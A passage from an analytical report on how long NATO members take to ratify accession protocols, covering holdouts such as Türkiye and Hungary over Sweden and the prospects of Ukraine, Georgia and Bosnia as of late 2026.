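|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50 | 2 | 191 | 291 | 133 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 244 | 211 | 191 | 180 | 260 | 3 |
| Germany | 129 | 251 | 239 | 349 | 196 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 353 | 313 | 247 | 350 | 286 | 15 |
| United States | 247 | 338 | 145 | 337 | 296 | 44 |
| Spain | 225 | 245 | 218 | 364 | 407 | 93 |
| Türkiye | 352 | 338 | 226 | 131 | 306 | 273, 570 |
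| Hungary | – | 272 | 104 | 53 | 168 | 269, 611 |

Before 2022, the Netherlands had a reputation for slow ratification. Its five earlier approvals took between 247 and 353 days from signature. Nezavisen also named it the slowest ally but gave lower figures, such as 275 days for the 2004 round, probably because it started counting after signature. In 2022 the Dutch still needed an act of parliament, which the database cites in its entry for Sweden, but they deposited their approval fifteen days after signature. The procedure can therefore be completed in about two weeks. In earlier rounds, the government and parliament spent the rest of the time on other priorities.

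Belgium took 244 days to ratify Montenegro's accession, and parliament had the bill for only 22 of them. The allies signed the accession protocol in May 2016, but the Belgian cabinet did not approve a draft bill until 20 October, 154 days later (news.belgium's *Instemming met het Protocol voor de toetreding van Montenegro tot de NAVO* (2016)). The government tabled the bill on 23 November, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2016), and the chamber adopted it on 15 December. Belgium deposited its ratification on 18 January 2017. More than 60% of the time had passed before ministers approved a draft, so a cabinet decision may be a useful sign of progress well before a vote appears on a parliamentary calendar.

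Summer recesses slow ratification considerably in an ordinary round. The allies signed the protocols for Albania and Croatia on 9 July 2008, just before most parliaments went on holiday, and the first ally to deposit its ratification, Hungary, did so on 21 October. They signed the protocols for Finland and Sweden at the same time of year, on 5 July 2022, but 22 of the 30 allies had deposited by 25 August. With war in Europe, governments fitted the votes in before the break. Croatia's parliament, for example, voted ten days after signature. Thirteen allies deposited in August, a month that accounted for only five of the 118 deposits in the five earlier rounds.

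Elections can delay ratification more than holidays do. Spain held general elections in April and November 2019 and had only a caretaker government, one that stays on to handle routine business, until January 2020. It deposited its approval of North Macedonia on 19 March 2020, about ten weeks after a full government took office and 101 days after the next slowest allies. The lack of a full government is probably the main reason for the delay. Spain was also the last to deposit for Montenegro, whose protocol had opened under another Spanish caretaker government, which lasted until the end of October 2016. In the three rounds before these, Spain took between 218 and 245 days, so it isn't usually slow to ratify.

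The United States also held an election during the Montenegro round. The Obama administration sent the protocol to the Senate in 2016, and the US deposited its ratification in April 2017, three months into the Trump administration. The US took 337 days, more than twice the 145 it took for Albania and Croatia. That earlier round overlapped with an election too, but the Senate voted in September 2008, before the election.

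Deadlines can speed up ratification. Nezavisen reported a recommendation that the allies finish ratifying North Macedonia's accession in time for the NATO meeting in London in December 2019. Iceland, the Netherlands, the United States and Italy deposited their ratifications in the three weeks before the meeting, and France and Türkiye followed within days. Spain, whose parliament had only just been elected, could not finish in time.

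A country's past ratification speed is a poor guide to the next round when its government's attitude to the candidate changes. Hungary was the first of 26 allies to approve Albania and Croatia and the fourth of 28 to approve Montenegro. It later took 611 days to ratify Sweden's accession.

### The slowest ally sets the date

A protocol takes effect only when the last ally's acceptance does, so the slowest ally determines the total time. The table compares the median ally with the slowest. It measures the time for Dutch approval of Montenegro up to 1 June 2017 and uses Albania's protocol for the 2009 round.

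| Candidate | Allies | Days, median ally | Days, slowest ally | Slowest ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 16 | 236 | 353 | Netherlands |
| Seven countries of the 2004 round | 19 | 251 | 338 | Türkiye, United States |
| Albania | 26 | 226 | 261 | Portugal |
| Montenegro | 28 | 249 | 378 | Netherlands |
| North Macedonia | 29 | 162 | 407 | Spain |
| Finland | 30 | 40 | 273 | Türkiye |
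| Sweden | 31 | 42 | 611 | Hungary |

Sweden had the longest wait, even though its median approval time was the second shortest. The typical ally approved it in six weeks, less than a fifth of the time the typical ally took for Albania, but this made no difference to when it could join. In the first months of a round, many quick approvals are encouraging but weak evidence of when the round will end.

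Spain was the last ally to ratify North Macedonia's accession, so its deposit determined when the protocol took effect. Allies deposited their ratifications an average of 176 days after signature. If every ally except Spain had been a month faster, that average would have fallen by 29 days, but the protocol would have taken effect on the same day. If Spain alone had been a month faster, the protocol would have taken effect a month sooner, even though the average would have fallen by only one day. Moving Spain's deposit earlier than 306 days after signature would not have helped further, because France and Türkiye would then have been the slowest.

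The Dutch government told parliament that the allies aimed to complete their approvals of Montenegro's membership in about nine months, with accession expected in April 2017 (Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2016)). Nineteen of the 28 allies finished within nine months, but the protocol took effect more than three months after that target, and Montenegro joined in June.

The last ally to ratify has varied. The Netherlands, Türkiye, the United States, Portugal, Spain and Hungary have all been last, and Slovenia was last for Croatia. Only the Netherlands and Türkiye have been last more than once. A forecaster who had studied the first five rounds would have watched the Netherlands and Spain in 2022, but both ratified within 93 days.

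### The chance that every ally finishes in time

Suppose each of 30 allies has a 98% chance of approving a protocol within a year, and suppose also that the allies are independent, meaning that one ally's speed gives no information about another's. The chance that all of them finish is 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

If each ally has a 98% chance of ratifying on time, the chance that all thirty do is about 55%. With today's 32 allies it is 52%, and with the 12 allies of 1951 it would have been 78%. Small changes in each ally's chance have large effects. At 99% per ally, the chance for all thirty is 74%, and at 95% it is only 21%. For a 90% chance overall, each ally would need a chance of about 99.65%.

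The 98% is close to the actual rate. In the seven rounds since 1997, the allies gave 179 approvals, and 175 of them (97.8%) took effect within 365 days of signature. The four late ones were the Dutch approval of Montenegro, Spain's of North Macedonia, and Türkiye's and Hungary's of Sweden. Counting the 28 joint approvals of Finland and Sweden only once lowers the rate to 97.4%. Using 97.8% and the number of allies in each round, the rule predicts that about four of the seven protocols would be in force within a year, and four were.

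That match is partly luck, because the result depends on how the late approvals are spread across rounds. The four late approvals fell in three rounds, so four of the seven protocols were on time. Only three would have been on time if each late approval had fallen in a different round, and six if all four had fallen in the same one. The rate per ally would have been 97.8% in every case.

Which of these versions is right depends on correlation, the tendency of allies to be fast or slow together. If each of 30 allies has a 98% chance of finishing on time, the probability that all of them do can be as high as 98%, if delays always coincide. It can be as low as 40%, if no two allies are ever late together and their 2% risks add up to 60%. If the allies are independent, the probability is 55%, which is nearer the bottom of the range.

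A middle case is more realistic. Suppose nine protocols in ten face a good climate, in which each ally has a 99.5% chance of finishing within the year, and the tenth faces a bad one, in which each ally has an 84.5% chance. Each ally's overall chance is still 98%. But the chance that all thirty finish is 86% in the good climate and under 1% in the bad one, or about 77% overall. Multiplying thirty 98% chances together gives an answer more than twenty points too low.

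Allies tend to speed up or slow down together. The median ally took 251 days in the 2004 round and about 40 in 2022, so whatever hurried one government in 2022 hurried most of the others. Allies also time their deposits by one another. For West Germany, twelve of the fourteen allies deposited between 18 April and 5 May 1955, according to the US government's list, after six months in which only Türkiye and Iceland had done so. Shared deadlines and recesses also make allies move together. These patterns are reasons to start a round with a figure somewhat above the one that assumes allies ratify independently.

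Treating all the allies as equally likely to be late is another simplification, and it errs in the other direction by making the estimate too high. If 29 allies each have a 99.9% chance of finishing on time and one has a 60% chance, the average is about 98.6%. Thirty allies at that average would have a 65% chance of all finishing on time. The unequal group has a 58% chance, and nearly all of the doubt comes from one ally. Identifying that ally improves the forecast more than refining the estimates for the other 29.

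The calculation gets simpler as allies ratify, because each one that finishes drops out of it. After Greece deposited its ratification on 14 October 2022, 101 days into the round, only Türkiye and Hungary remained for either candidate. If each had a 70% chance of approving Sweden by some deadline, and the two decisions were independent, the chance that both would approve in time would be 49%. But Finabel reports that Hungary's parliament held back its vote until Türkiye had decided, so the decisions were not independent. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that Türkiye approves in time by the chance that Hungary also does so once Türkiye has. If the second figure is 90%, the result is 63%. Both probabilities depend on what the two governments wanted and how long they were prepared to wait.

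## When a member withholds approval

Sweden joined NATO almost seventeen months after every signatory except Türkiye and Hungary had approved its protocol, and procedure explains very little of that wait. Türkiye and Hungary were holdouts, members that delay their approval for political reasons. Hungary's parliament took more than a year and a half to vote on Sweden, though it once approved a pay rise for the prime minister in ten days, according to *How Orbán became the last one* (2024) by the Hungarian news site Telex.

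### Türkiye's objections and the Madrid memorandum

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, objected before Finland or Sweden had applied. On 13 May 2022 he told reporters that he did not look favourably on their joining and called Scandinavian countries "guesthouses" for terrorist organisations, according to Axios' *Erdoğan says Turkey does not support Finland and Sweden joining NATO* (2022). Two days later his foreign minister said the two countries had to stop supporting terrorists, give security guarantees and lift their restrictions on arms exports to Türkiye, according to DW's *Turkey lists demands for Finland and Sweden bids* (2022). The minister denied that Türkiye was seeking leverage.

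The Turkish government used the word "terrorists" mainly for the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the EU and the United States also list as terrorist, and for followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher it blamed for a failed coup in 2016. The arms restrictions dated from Türkiye's 2019 operation against Kurdish forces in Syria.

A further demand concerned the United States. The Warsaw research institute OSW published *Turkey's veto towards Finland's and Sweden's NATO membership bid?* (2022) on 18 May, the day the two countries applied. It judged that Türkiye's opposition was conditional and that an agreement was the most likely outcome. It thought the most important concession was probably American consent to sell Türkiye F-16 fighter jets, which the US Congress was blocking. Neither Finland nor Sweden could grant that consent.

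The foreign ministers of Türkiye, Finland and Sweden signed the *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022) in Madrid on 28 June 2022, the day before the allies decided to invite Finland and Sweden to join NATO. The two countries agreed not to support the Gülen movement or the main Kurdish militia in Syria, to act against PKK fundraising and recruitment, and to handle Turkish extradition requests "expeditiously and thoroughly". They also confirmed that no arms embargo remained in place. In return, Türkiye agreed to support their invitation at the Madrid summit.

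Türkiye gave up its veto over the invitation to Finland and Sweden, but it could still block their membership because the memorandum contained no promise to ratify and no date for doing so. Finland and Sweden did not promise a particular number of extraditions, so Türkiye could later argue that they had not done enough. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's announcement, *The foreign ministers of Finland, Sweden and Türkiye signed a trilateral memorandum*, called the deal a political commitment.

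### Finland goes first

Türkiye's talks with Sweden went badly over the following winter. Demonstrators in Sweden hung an effigy of Erdoğan, and a far-right activist burned a copy of the Quran. In late January 2023 Erdoğan hinted that Türkiye might admit Finland without Sweden, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. On 17 March he signed the decision to send Finland's protocol to parliament while Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, was visiting Ankara. Erdoğan wanted parliament to vote before Türkiye's elections of 14 May and said a vote on Sweden would depend on extraditions, according to The Local's *Erdoğan asks parliament to vote on Finland's Nato bid alone* (2023). Parliament approved Finland's membership on 30 March.

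Finland had not met all of Türkiye's demands either. *Türkiye Approves Sweden's Accession to NATO* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2024) names extradition as one it left unmet. Türkiye therefore did not require full compliance before giving its approval. OSW later attributed Finland's approval to its Kurdish diaspora being much smaller than Sweden's, which gave Türkiye less to complain about. Türkiye also gave up little by separating the two, since it kept its veto over Sweden and, with it, leverage over the United States.

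Hungary approved Finland in the same fortnight. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán visited Ankara on 16 March, Hungary announced its decision the next day, and its parliament voted on 27 March, three days before Türkiye's. Neither country approved Sweden at that time.

### Vilnius and the F-16s

On 10 July 2023, the eve of NATO's summit in Vilnius, Erdoğan met Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg. According to their joint statement, published by NATO, Sweden had already amended its constitution, changed its laws, expanded its cooperation against the PKK and resumed arms exports to Türkiye. Sweden now also promised an annual security meeting between ministers and support for Türkiye's stalled EU accession, a modernised EU customs union and easier visas. NATO would appoint its first special coordinator for counter-terrorism. Erdoğan and Charles Michel, then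 president of the European Council, also agreed to "reinvigorate" relations between Türkiye and the EU, according to Agence Europe's *President Erdoğan agrees to push forward Sweden's accession process*.

In return, Türkiye agreed to send Sweden's protocol to parliament and work with it "to ensure ratification". The joint statement again gave no date. OSW's *Sweden in NATO*, written that autumn, reports an understanding that parliament would ratify in October, after its summer recess. Erdoğan sent the protocol on 23 October, 105 days after the meeting. A parliamentary committee approved it in December, and the full parliament did so on 23 January 2024, by 287 votes to 55 with four abstentions.

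By then the F-16s were openly part of the bargain. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had told Türkiye at least three times in a year that it would not get the jets unless it approved Sweden's membership, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in Global Voices' *Turkey's sweet F-16s deal* (2024). The Biden administration favoured the sale, but leading members of Congress objected to Türkiye's human rights record and worried that it might use the jets against Greece. They softened their tone after Erdoğan visited Greece at the end of 2023.

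The two governments then completed the exchange in small steps, each holding something back until the other had moved:

- On 23 January the Turkish parliament voted.
- On 24 January President Joe Biden wrote to the leaders of key congressional committees that he would formally notify them of the sale once Türkiye had completed Sweden's accession, according to JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024).
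- On 25 January Erdoğan signed the approval.
- On 26 January Türkiye deposited it in Washington. Hours later the State Department notified Congress of a $23 billion sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrades for 79 older ones, as Lee (2024), in *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece*, reported for the Associated Press.

A US official told the news agency AFP that Washington had withheld its approval until the Turkish documents arrived (SpaceWar's *Washington approves sale of F-16 warplanes to Turkey* (2024)).

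Observers disagree about which concession ended the delay. PISM credits Sweden's anti-terrorism legislation of June 2023 with softening Türkiye's position, whereas Lee reports that Türkiye had made its approval conditional on the jets. The dates suggest that both mattered, at different stages. Sweden changed its laws shortly before Erdoğan agreed to send the protocol to parliament. But those changes were in place by July, so they cannot explain why parliament voted in January rather than October. The main change between those two months was in Congress.

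In *It's Swe-done* (Skaluba, Braw and colleagues, 2024), Christopher Skaluba also blames the ties that Erdoğan and Orbán had with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Those ties may have made both leaders more willing to wait, but they don't explain well why Finland joined before Sweden. Finland has a long border with Russia and Sweden has none, so a delay meant to please Putin would more naturally have targeted Finland.

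### Hungary's shifting reasons

Hungary never published a list of demands. Its government submitted the bills to ratify Finland's and Sweden's accession in July 2022, and for months its officials said parliament was too busy. In early 2023 members of Fidesz, Orbán's party, began to complain that Finnish and Swedish politicians had insulted Hungary by criticising the state of its democracy. By autumn they were objecting to a 2019 Swedish educational film that made similar criticisms, and a junior minister was raising concerns about crime in Sweden.

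Outside observers suspected that Hungary was delaying its vote to obtain billions of euros that the EU was withholding from it over the rule of law. The Associated Press discussed this possible motive in PBS NewsHour's *Hungary pressures EU by delaying Finland, Sweden NATO vote*. No public evidence shows that Hungary got any of the money in exchange for a vote on NATO.

The Hungarian government's promises were of very little use to forecasters. Officials first spoke of a vote by the end of 2022. That November, Poland's prime minister said that Orbán had promised him one early in 2023, as the investigative outlet VSquare reported. Government politicians repeatedly said that Hungary would not be the last to approve, and for Finland this proved true by four days. In July 2023, after the Vilnius agreement, Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó called completing Sweden's ratification "only a technical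 question" (SpaceWar's *Hungary ratifying Sweden NATO bid now 'technicality'* (2023)). On 24 October, the day after Erdoğan sent Sweden's protocol to parliament, Hungary's parliament refused to schedule a vote, according to PBS NewsHour's *Hungary in the spotlight after Turkey approves Sweden's bid to join NATO* (2023).

After the Turkish vote of 23 January 2024, Hungary was the only member that had not approved Sweden's membership. The same day, Orbán invited Kristersson to Budapest, and Sweden's foreign minister replied that he saw no reason for talks there. Kristersson went a month later, and the two leaders announced that Hungary would buy four Swedish Gripen fighter jets and extend the service contract for those it already had. On 26 February, the scheduled first day of its spring session, Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership by 188 votes to 6 (Spike, 2024, *Hungary's parliament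 ratifies Sweden's bid to join NATO*). The approval still needed a president's signature, and Hungary's president had just resigned over an unrelated scandal. Her successor was due to take office on 5 March, and Hungary deposited its approval on 7 March.

The Gripen purchase was probably a way for Orbán to save face. Robert Dalsjö of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told Spike that Orbán had been hiding behind Erdoğan and needed something to justify changing course once Türkiye moved. DW's *Sweden in NATO, Hungary in isolation* (2024) notes that Hungary had already flown Gripens for almost twenty years and was paying for the jets.

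### Earlier hold-ups

Greece kept the country now called North Macedonia out of NATO for ten years. At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, the allies invited Albania and Croatia but not Macedonia, because Greece held that the name "Macedonia" implied a claim to the Greek region of the same name. *North Macedonia's NATO membership*, published by European Western Balkans, quotes the Macedonian foreign minister's complaint that the allies had punished his country "not because of what we have done but because of who we are". The allies would not invite the country until the dispute was settled, so Greece never had to refuse to ratify a signed accession protocol.

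Greece and Macedonia settled their dispute in June 2018 with the Prespa Agreement, which changed Macedonia's name, and the allies invited it to join the following month. New governments had taken office in Greece in 2015 and in Macedonia in 2017, which probably made a deal easier. The agreement could still have failed in Greece's parliament, which approved it on 25 January 2019 by a margin of three votes, with at least six in ten Greeks opposed, according to *Greek parliament endorses Macedonia treaty* (Carr, 2019). On 8 February, two days after the allies signed the accession protocol, Greece became the first to ratify it, by 153 votes to 140 (Dimitrievska, 2019, *Greek parliament ratifies Nato accession protocol with Macedonia*). A member that has withheld approval may therefore ratify quickly once its demands are met.

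Slovenia was late to approve Croatia's NATO accession in 2009, partly because of a dispute over Slovenia's state accounts. Ratification required two thirds of parliament, so the government needed the votes of the main opposition party, the SDS. The party withheld them in a dispute over whether the 2007 accounts should show a surplus or a deficit. Parliament passed the accounts on 9 February and approved the accession protocols the same day, according to the news agency Trend and the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *MFAEI welcomes decision by Slovenia's National Assembly to accept Protocol* (2009).

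A small nationalist party then sought a referendum on Croatia's membership because of a border dispute. It had 35 days to collect 40,000 signatures, the Croatian news agency Hina reported. It collected about 1,100, according to *Slovenia Ratifies Croatian NATO Entry* (2009), a post on Pengovsky's Slovenian political blog. The period ended on 26 March, and Slovenia deposited its approval of Croatia on 30 March, 27 days after its approval of Albania, which the petition did not cover. But Portugal did not deposit its own approval of Croatia until 27 March, so the petition delayed Croatia's protocol by three days.

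In 1982 Greece was the last ally to accept Spain's protocol. It attached a declaration that it would not accept any change to NATO's naval command boundaries in the eastern Mediterranean because of Spain's membership. The declaration appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty on the Accession of Spain* (1982). Portugal had deposited its acceptance the day before, so any hesitation by Greece delayed Spain by one day. Such a declaration lets a government put an objection on record without blocking the candidate.

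The next table compares these cases. The last column gives the days between the holdout's deposit and that of the slowest ally that was not withholding approval.

| Holdout | Candidate | What it asked for | What it got | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Spain | No change to naval command boundaries | Its own declaration on record | 1 |
| Greece | North Macedonia | A different name | A different name | Over ten years, before the invitation |
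| Slovenia (opposition, then petitioners) | Croatia | The opposition's version of the 2007 accounts; a referendum | The accounts; no referendum | 3 |
| Türkiye | Finland | Action against Kurdish and Gülenist groups, extraditions, arms exports | Policy commitments and arms exports, but not all the extraditions | 172 |
| Hungary | Finland | An end to criticism | A parliamentary visit, no apology | 168 |
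| Türkiye | Sweden | The same as from Finland, plus F-16s and closer EU ties | New laws, arms exports, promises of support in the EU, F-16s | 469 |
| Hungary | Sweden | "Respect" and better relations | A prime ministerial visit and a Gripen contract | 510 |

### What ended the delays and what gave warning

Concessions ended the two longest delays. Macedonia could meet the demand itself by changing its name, but Sweden's delay also involved a demand for American jets, which Sweden could not supply. When a holdout wants something from a third party, the candidate's own progress is a poor guide to timing. Sweden had met most of its Madrid commitments by July 2023 and still waited eight months to join.

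Türkiye kept delaying Sweden's accession after its May 2023 elections. Petr Tůma, a Czech diplomat writing for the Atlantic Council that March, hoped that Türkiye would ratify Sweden's protocol between the elections and NATO's July summit. Erdoğan won re-election, but parliament did not approve the protocol until eight months after the first round of voting. Once an election is over, a member has one less reason to delay, but it may still withhold approval if its demands haven't been met.

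Hungary's delay ended because Türkiye's did. Tůma had also expected this, writing that Hungary would probably follow Türkiye and might seek a "sweetener" for doing so, and both happened. The useful signs about Hungary came from Ankara, but forecasters had to watch the right Turkish step. Hungary did nothing when Erdoğan sent Sweden's protocol to parliament in October, and it voted 34 days after the Turkish parliament did.

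The date a protocol reached the Turkish parliament was an unreliable sign of when Türkiye would finish ratifying it. Parliament approved Finland's protocol 13 days after receiving it and Sweden's after 92. Its task was the same both times, but by March 2023 the Turkish government had nothing left to bargain for over Finland, while the F-16 sale was still unsettled when the government submitted Sweden's protocol.

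Other signs were public from the start. The Madrid memorandum had no clause on ratification. Türkiye's demands also grew, which is a sign that a settlement is not near. OSW reported in May 2022 that Türkiye had long sought the extradition of at least 24 people, while Telex reports that by the spring of 2023 it was asking Sweden for 120. In Slovenia the signs were easier to read because the rules set a two-thirds majority, a signature target and a closing date.

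### Do summits work as deadlines?

Governments often treat the next NATO summit as a target date for admitting a candidate. The United States and other allies hoped that Finland and Sweden would both be members by the Vilnius summit, according to Duvar English's *Turkish parliament ratifies Finland's NATO membership*. Finnish President Niinistö said in Ankara that he would like to see "an alliance of 32 members" in Vilnius (Office of the President of Finland's *President Niinistö on his visit to Türkiye* (2023)), but the alliance had 31 members when the summit took place.

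The Vilnius summit did have an effect, since Erdoğan agreed to Sweden's membership the evening before it opened, after more than a year of objections. The next morning Stoltenberg said the agreement "ensures" Sweden would become a full member (Stoltenberg (2023), in *Doorstep statement*). He was right, but Türkiye deposited its approval 200 days after the agreement, and Sweden joined 241 days after it. The October date that OSW reported also passed without a vote.

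Summits press leaders to make decisions they can make on the spot, such as issuing an invitation or a promise. On the eve of the 2022 Madrid summit, for example, Türkiye agreed to support an invitation. Membership requires parliamentary votes and the deposit of ratifications, and by 10 July 2023 there was no time left for them. Hungary's parliament had ended its extraordinary summer session three days earlier, and the Turkish vote was to wait until after the recess. The F-16 sale depended on members of Congress who were not part of the talks.

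Slovenia's delay in ratifying Croatia's membership in 2009 ended when the legal time limit on a referendum petition ran out, so the Strasbourg summit can have hurried only the last four days of paperwork. If the petitioners had collected 40,000 signatures, they could have forced a referendum that ran past the summit. The timing fits the deadline theory, since NATO's spokesman warned that February that the country was in a "serious race against time" (STA's *NATO Concerned about Ratification of Croatia's Membership in Slovenia*) and Slovenia deposited its ratification days before the summit. But Greece let both the Bucharest and Strasbourg summits pass without lifting its block on Macedonia.

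An upcoming summit should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a reluctant leader will announce a change of position. It should raise the estimate for membership by the summit date only if the remaining steps are short and no member is still holding out for something.

### Why hold-ups need their own estimate

Thirty allies signed Sweden's protocol. The 28 that were not bargaining took an average of 40 days to deposit their approvals, and none took more than 101. Türkiye took 570 days and Hungary 611. The average for all thirty is 77 days, nearly twice the average for the 28 and less than a seventh of Türkiye's time. Statisticians would call this a mixture of two populations, because two different processes produced the numbers and a single average describes neither well.

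Ordinary ratification is a series of steps, such as a cabinet decision, a committee report, a vote and a signature. Each step takes a roughly predictable time, and completing it shortens the time left. Elections and recesses add delays, but a forecaster can look up most of their dates in advance. Spain, for example, was slow to approve North Macedonia's accession in a year when it held two elections.

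Bargaining has no such steps. It ends when someone meets the holdout's demand or the holdout decides it has nothing more to gain by waiting, and there is no typical wait for either. Sweden was no closer to a vote after a year of Hungarian delay than after a month, because Hungary's parliament had done none of the work and could do all of it quickly whenever Orbán wished. The holdout may also demand more as time passes, since its approval becomes more valuable as the other allies finish.

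A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that an ally will withhold approval and how long the dispute would take to settle. There is little evidence for either estimate. In the seven rounds since 1997, political hold-ups after signature delayed accession by more than a few days only for Finland and Sweden, and those two delays had the same causes. There are in effect only two episodes from which to estimate the length of a serious hold-up, one of less than two years and one of more than ten.

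Greece's long block on North Macedonia's membership does not appear in any table of ratification times, because it came before the allies had invited the country to join. By that measure, North Macedonia's accession was ordinary. An unresolved dispute with a member may delay a candidate far longer before the invitation than after it.

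## Candidates that have not been invited

Every duration given so far comes from a country that joined. The earlier tables start at an invitation or a signature, so they leave out Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the allies have not invited. To learn how often candidates succeed, a forecaster has to start counting before the invitation.

The next table follows the countries that have sought membership since the end of the Cold War up to 5 December 2026.

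| Stage reached | Countries | Members by December 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared that it wanted to join | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Offer of an intensified dialogue, 2005–08 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Offer of a place in the MAP | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Promise of membership or an invitation, with no date, 2008 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Invitation to accession talks | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Signed protocol | 16 | 16 | 100% |

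Every country that fell behind did so before its invitation. Of the four countries offered an intensified dialogue, only Montenegro has joined, and of the three that received a promise in 2008, only North Macedonia has. A forecaster can be nearly certain that an invited country will eventually join. For a country without an invitation, the forecast depends heavily on which row of the table the forecaster uses.

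The 92% success rate makes the MAP look more reliable than it is. The allies chose who entered the plan, and in 2008 they turned down Ukraine and Georgia, with Germany and France leading the opposition. Seven of the eleven successes also came from the 2004 round. If each round is counted once, four of five succeeded, or 80%.

### Ukraine

At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, the allies declared that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members of NATO" but set no date. In 2010, under President Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that ruled out joining military alliances. Parliament repealed the law in 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, and added the goal of NATO membership to the constitution in 2019. On 30 September 2022, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine applied for fast-track accession. The allies agreed in 2023 that Ukraine could skip the MAP, and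 in 2024 they called its path to membership "irreversible", but they did not invite it either time.

NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte told the alliance's Parliamentary Assembly in Berlin on 23 November 2026 that Ukraine still had a prospect of joining but that the members were not unanimous, as News.at's *Rutte* (2026) and APA's *Secretary General* (2026) reported. In early December, he again called Ukraine's path irreversible and acknowledged that the 32 members had no consensus, according to *Рютте сделал новое заявление о пути Украины в НАТО* by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. For a forecast with a deadline, the lack of consensus matters far more than the word "irreversible", because Article 10 requires unanimity.

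The proposed terms for ending the war have changed quickly. President Donald Trump ruled out Ukrainian membership in early 2025, and that November a 28-point American draft would have required Ukraine to renounce membership in its constitution and NATO to rule it out in its statutes. A later US plan offered Ukraine EU membership and an investment programme if it dropped its NATO bid, according to Meduza's *US peace plan would offer Ukraine EU membership in exchange for dropping* (2026), which summarised a report in *The Economist* on 23 October 2026.

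Four weeks later *The Wall Street Journal* reported almost the reverse. The American envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had discussed full NATO membership for Ukraine if it gave up the part of the eastern Donbas region that it still held, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary, *Jared Kushner floats Ukraine NATO membership if Kyiv cedes Donbas to Russia*. The alternative was to freeze the front line and give Ukraine security guarantees by treaty. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed that the Americans had raised NATO membership, but he has repeatedly said that Ukraine will not give up land.

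The report should raise a forecast of Ukrainian membership only slightly, because nobody had accepted the idea and it was unclear whether Trump had changed his mind. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was time to discuss membership, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had told aides that Ukraine would not join in his lifetime. Russia wanted Ukraine to remove the goal of joining NATO from its constitution, according to *U.S. weighs NATO membership for Ukraine in possible peace deal with Russia* (Ali, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency about the same report. Russia also wanted to keep NATO troops and equipment out of Ukraine and to end Western arms deliveries.

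Even if the allies suddenly agreed to admit Ukraine, it would still have to complete the usual accession steps. If they had invited it on 5 December 2026 and the process took 279 days, as it did for Finland in the fastest accession since 1997, Ukraine would join on 10 September 2027. Joining by an earlier deadline would require both a political reversal and a faster accession than Finland's.

### Georgia

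Georgia received the same promise as Ukraine in 2008 and fought a war with Russia four months later. Russian forces have stayed in the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Georgia nevertheless worked closely with NATO for years, and in 2018 it added the goal of joining to its constitution.

Relations between NATO and Georgia have worsened since Georgia's disputed parliamentary elections of October 2024. Rutte wrote in his annual report for 2025 that NATO had scaled back cooperation with Georgia, according to The Messenger's *Georgia Sidelined From NATO Summit's Main Agenda for Second Year Running* (2026). Georgia's foreign minister attended the Vilnius summit in 2023 and the Washington summit in 2024. In July 2026 his successor attended only a conference held alongside the Ankara summit. Tinatin Khidasheli, a former defence minister and a critic of the government, described relations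 as "effectively frozen".

*Georgia Left Out of NATO Summit as EU Relations Continue to Deteriorate* (Dubovyk, 2026) describes the Ankara summit as the first in years to which NATO did not invite Georgia, whereas The Messenger describes it as the second in a row that excluded Georgia from the main proceedings. A deputy speaker from Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, said that NATO had not invited any country outside the alliance. But The Messenger lists the presidents of Ukraine and South Korea and ministers from several other partner countries among the expected guests.

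Georgian Dream politicians have also begun to describe membership as a false promise. UNN's *В Грузии заявили, что НАТО годами вводило в заблуждение Украину и Грузию* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Kakha Kaladze, Tbilisi's mayor and the party's general secretary, accused NATO of misleading Georgia and Ukraine for years. Vesti.ru's *Каладзе раскритиковал политику НАТО в отношении Грузии и Украины* (2026), from a Russian state broadcaster, adds that Tornike Pagava, a deputy committee chair, said that if NATO stopped enlarging, Georgia would follow a "multi-vector" policy, keeping ties with several powers without committing to one bloc. The broadcaster has an interest in publicising such statements, but they fit what Georgian Dream's critics in Georgia describe.

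### Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia is formally part of NATO's accession process but faces a domestic veto on joining. It joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with non-members, in 2006, and NATO invited it into the MAP in 2010, according to Xinhua's *BiH needs to raise defense spending to meet NATO standards* (2026). The allies required Bosnia to register its military property as belonging to the central state, and agreed to accept its first annual programme only in December 2018.

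The leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of Bosnia, oppose membership, and its assembly declared military neutrality in 2017. Bosnia's presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. If the other two outvote the Serb member, he can declare that the decision harms a vital interest of Republika Srpska. Its assembly can then overturn the decision by a two-thirds vote, however many reforms Bosnia has passed.

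Bosnian officials who favour membership report steady progress. Deputy Foreign Minister Josip Brkić said in November 2026 that Bosnia had carried out about 70% of its individual partnership programme with NATO (Ćosić, *Zamjenik ministra vanjskih poslova BiH*, 2026). On 1 December Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak member of the presidency, said the country had met every condition for an invitation (Oslobođenje, *Bećirović*, 2026).

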